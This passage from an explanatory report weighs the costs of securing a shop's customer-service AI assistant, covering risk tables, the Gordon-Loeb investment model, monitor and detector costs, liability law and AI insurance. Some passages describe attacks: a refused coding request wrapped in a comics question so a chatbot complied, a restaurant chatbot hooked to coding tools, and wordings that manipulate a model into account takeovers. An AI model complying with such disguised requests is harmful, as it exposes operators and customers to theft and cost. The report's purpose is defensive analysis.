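| No customers leave | $4 million | $45,000 | 7 years |
| 5% leave, each costing three years of margin | $10 million | $45,000 | 19 years |
| A stolen account costs $200 | $1.6 million | $45,000 | 3 years |
| The shop stops the attack after 500 attempts and 0.2% leave | $480,000 | $45,000 | 11 months |
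| A conversation with staff costs $10 | $4.8 million | $95,000 | 4 years |

Stopping the attack early has the largest effect in the table. A shop that can stop attacks early can keep permissions that would be too dangerous for a slower shop.

The shop can also keep the permission and have code check a passcode sent to the customer's current phone or email address. Suppose one customer in ten has lost access to both and needs a person, and the check cuts the chance of the large loss to 0.2% a month:

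| Choice for account recovery | Saving | Expected large loss | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges who the customer is | $45,000 | $96,000 | −$51,000 |
| Code checks a passcode | $40,500 | $9,600 | $30,900 |
| Remove the permission | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The probability of a takeover is the weakest part of this calculation. By the 3/n rule, the shop would need about 320 months without a takeover, or nearly 27 years, to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold, so it has to judge from the design instead. If the model makes the decision, an attacker needs only one wording that works, so even 2% a month may be too low. A figure like 0.2% is easier to believe if the decision is made in code that has rejected every forbidden request in testing.

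### How much to spend on protection

Once the business has decided to keep something risky, it has to choose how much to spend on protecting it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the model that most later work starts from. It uses four quantities:

- λ is the loss if a breach happens.
- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the business spends nothing more.
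- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the business has spent z.

Writing L for t × λ, the expected loss without further spending is vL, and the net benefit of spending z is

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The business should keep spending for as long as another dollar lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar.

Suppose $10,000 a month would halve the shop's 2% chance of the large loss, $20,000 would cut it to a third, and $30,000 to a quarter:

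| Monthly spending | Chance of the large loss | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| $10,000 | 1% | $48,000 | $58,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.67% | $32,000 | $52,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.5% | $24,000 | $54,000 |

The best amount to spend is about $21,000 a month, or 22% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), the best amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss and is usually well below that. The shop's example belongs to the first family, with β = 1, so its limit is about $35,000 a month.

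Even at the best level of spending, the shop's total cost is $52,000, which is more than the $45,000 that the permission saves. The model gives the cheapest way to protect something but doesn't include the option of giving it up. It also holds the probability of an attack fixed, although Gordon and Loeb mention in a footnote that a firm can lower that probability by restricting access. They also found that in the second family the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very vulnerable things can cost too much to protect. A permission protected only by an AI model may be too vulnerable to be worth protecting.

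The 37% limit depends on assuming one threat, one period, a fixed loss, and a business that cares only about the average result. The other assumptions are that each extra dollar makes an attack less likely to succeed, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money brings the probability to zero.

In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that these assumptions don't guarantee the limit. He found that when enough money can remove a threat completely, the best amount to spend could approach 50% of the expected loss. An adjusted version, in which a little risk always remains, met all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and gave the same result. When he relaxed a condition on how smoothly the risk falls, the best amount could approach 100%.

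*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits a 2012 paper by Baryshnikov with proving that the rule holds in full generality. The rule can't hold without a further condition, since Willemson's counterexample is easy to check. It does hold if each extra dollar removes no more of the remaining risk, as a percentage, than the dollar before. In Willemson's cases, that percentage grows as the threat nears zero. A code check can behave similarly, because half a check may be worth little and a complete one may remove nearly all the risk.

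Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that spending based on Gordon and Loeb's model is often too low, and that it is sometimes worth spending up to the full potential loss. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) covers several periods and allows for sudden changes in technology. It finds that spending less now can be sensible when a better technology may be coming. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lets attacks arrive in bursts, which is closer to what happens when an attack method spreads.

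So 37% is a poor budget target, but it can help the shop decide when to question a price. If a security company wants $80,000 a month to guard against an expected loss of $96,000, the shop should ask for evidence that the product removes nearly all of the risk.

### Where loss figures come from

A business that has never had a serious attack may take its figure for λ from a survey. Gordon and Loeb quote a 2001 survey by the Computer Security Institute, conducted with the FBI's participation, in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach within a year and the average loss was more than $2 million. But the average covers only the organisations that gave an estimate, and they may have been the ones whose losses were large enough to be worth adding up.

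The best-known current survey is the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which IBM sponsors and the Ponemon Institute carries out. Its 2025 edition gave a worldwide average of $4.44 million per breach. Ponemon interviews people at companies that have had a breach, then adds up the cost of activities such as investigation and notification and an estimate of lost business. The companies aren't a random sample, the average excludes the very largest breaches, and IBM sells security products.

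One or two huge losses may account for much of such an average, as with the 21% average fall in share prices. The shop will get a better figure by multiplying its own number of accounts by the cost of repairing one.

### What the defences cost

The text detector described earlier flags about 5,045 conversations a month, of which 45 are attacks. At $5 each, reviewing the flags costs the shop about $25,000. Those 45 attacks would have taken $1,800 in total, on average, so the review costs 14 times as much as the theft it prevents. It could still pay for itself if it lowered the monthly chance of the large takeover by about half a percentage point.

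| Defence (invented shop) | Monthly cost | What it must achieve to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review every flagged conversation | $25,225 | Stop the 45 attacks and lower the chance of the large loss by 0.5 points |
| A second model reads every conversation, at 5 cents each | $25,000 | Much the same |
| A second model reads only the 10,000 proposed refunds, and staff review its false alarms | $1,365 | Stop seven successful refund frauds |
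| Code checks actions, and staff review about 95 flags | $475 | Stop three successful refund frauds |
| A detector that blocks almost half of legitimate tasks | $1.2 million | Lower the chance of the large loss by 25 points |

The third row uses the 1.73% false positive rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured for their monitor. The last row uses the Protect AI detector from Nasr and colleagues' tests. Even eliminating the risk would not justify that detector's cost here, because the chance of the large loss is only 2% to begin with.

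A second model also makes customers wait. The shop can measure the effect by adding the delay for a random half of them and counting how many give up on the assistant. Each 1% of customers who turn to staff instead costs the shop $22,500 a month, nearly as much as the extra model calls.

The text detector also flags 5,000 innocent customers a month. If one in a hundred of them is annoyed enough to leave, each month of false alarms costs the shop $2,000 of yearly margin, the same as a month of ordinary theft.

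### Outsiders who run up the bill

Some people only want the chatbot's computing power. Brejlová describes how the security researcher Chema Alonso got programming help from a comics shop's chatbot. It refused when he asked directly, but helped when he attached the request to a question about comics. He then showed how to turn such a chatbot into a service that other people could use.

In March 2026 developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one of them worked out how the chat window communicated with the company's servers. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a coding tool and published instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its software to prevent this, though Chipotle has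 also said a widely shared example was fake.

Lawyers told Gizmodo that ordinary use of a public chatbot for unintended purposes was unlikely to count as criminal hacking. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Chipotle might have had a claim under its terms of use, but it would have struggled to prove damages, and a law professor thought its costs hadn't meaningfully changed.

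The documented cases with large sums involve stolen access keys. In March 2026 someone stole a key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for those credits, so the $600,000 is the value of the credits used, not METR's loss. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its security company Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Limits on the chat don't help because a thief with a key doesn't need the chat window, so the operator needs a spending limit on the key itself.

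*This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that a company may do best to ignore freeloaders who misuse its chat window and concentrate on serving customers. The invented shop's figures support this when there are few freeloaders. If they account for 1% of conversations, they cost the shop $2,500 a month. A filter would cost more than that if it wrongly sent more than about 550 genuine customers a month to staff, or roughly one in 900.

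A person misusing the assistant through a program that sent one request a second would make 2.6 million requests in a month. If each cost as much as a normal conversation, the bill would be $1.3 million, more than half of what the assistant saves. A limit on messages per visitor would prevent most of this without any need to judge what the messages are about.

A limit on the assistant's total spending is riskier. An attacker could deliberately reach the limit and leave the shop paying $75,000 a day for staff to replace the assistant. The total limit should therefore trigger an alert well before it switches anything off.

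### Who is liable

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned an error, not an attack, but the reasoning could apply to both. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it gave him misleading information through a lack of care, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. If an attacker had planted the answer, the main dispute would probably be whether the airline had taken reasonable care to prevent manipulation. An operator's main evidence would then be its test results and logs. Air Canada weakened its own defence by relying on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal.

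The position is less clear when the customer gets the chatbot to offer something absurd. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a Syracuse University law journal, cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose chatbot offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order for more than £8,000. The article argues that courts should apply apparent authority, the principle that a business is bound by an agent whom customers reasonably believe it has authorised. That would help a customer who received the offer unprompted more than one who had coaxed it out of the chatbot.

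The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without any proof of fault. A security weakness can be a defect, and a company that sells a supplier's software under its own name can count as the manufacturer.

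But the Directive covers only death and injury (including medically certified psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability on their own. So if a corrupted assistant sends a customer to a fraudster's phone line, the customer couldn't claim the stolen money under the Directive. Someone who loses their only copies of family photographs in an account takeover might have a claim, unless the company can restore them from a backup. Contract, negligence and data protection laws still apply.

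Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update after the starting date can bring an older product under the new rules. National laws may be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, that had finished writing the Directive into their own law by about August. It also explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

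A company can't use a contract to escape this liability to an injured person, as Reed Smith points out, but it can agree with its supplier on which of them ultimately pays. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who is responsible for security updates, who compensates whom, and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim.

Supplier contracts commonly limit damages to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the invented shop paid its supplier $1 million a year on those terms, it would bear at least $3.8 million of the $4.8 million loss, even if the supplier were entirely at fault. The supplier would probably also argue that the shop chose the assistant's permissions.

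### What insurance covers

Until recently, many business insurance policies covered losses involving AI because they didn't mention it. For example, according to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and technology errors-and-omissions policies could pay for liability from software failures. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI failure interrupts operations.

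Insurers have begun to close this gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the broadest, which removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" systems that create content or responses. A fraud classifier doesn't seem to fit that definition.

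The exclusion may change little for the shop's refund thefts, because this type of policy mainly covers other people's claims for bodily injury, property damage and certain advertising harms. The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion for errors-and-omissions and directors' policies, which are more likely to cover customers' financial claims. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the standard exclusions.

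John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In the Instagram takeovers, for example, Meta blamed a separate piece of code, while most outsiders blamed the chatbot. Under an exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI, that disagreement could decide whether the insurer pays.

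Some insurers now sell the cover separately. PYMNTS describes a product, launched at Lloyd's of London in May 2025 through the startup Armilla, for businesses that are sued over an AI product's poor performance. A broader policy from Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized US businesses, will be available from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says it can cover money lost when someone manipulates an AI agent, as well as runaway usage charges and bills that thieves run up with stolen keys.

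Take-up of AI-specific insurance still seems low. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies haven't bought such a policy. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in the market growing.

With the passcode check in place, the invented shop's expected large loss is about $115,000 a year. An insurer has to charge more than that on average to stay in business, so full cover makes sense mainly if the shop couldn't survive losing $4.8 million at once. Insurance probably wouldn't cover the $800,000 of margin lost when customers leave.

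Before buying, the shop should also check how the policy counts incidents. Suppose the shop has to pay the first $10,000 of each incident, and each of the 4,000 stolen accounts costs it $1,000. If the insurer treats the thefts as a single incident, it pays $3.99 million, up to the policy's limit. If it treats them as 4,000 separate incidents, it pays nothing, because each loss is below $10,000.
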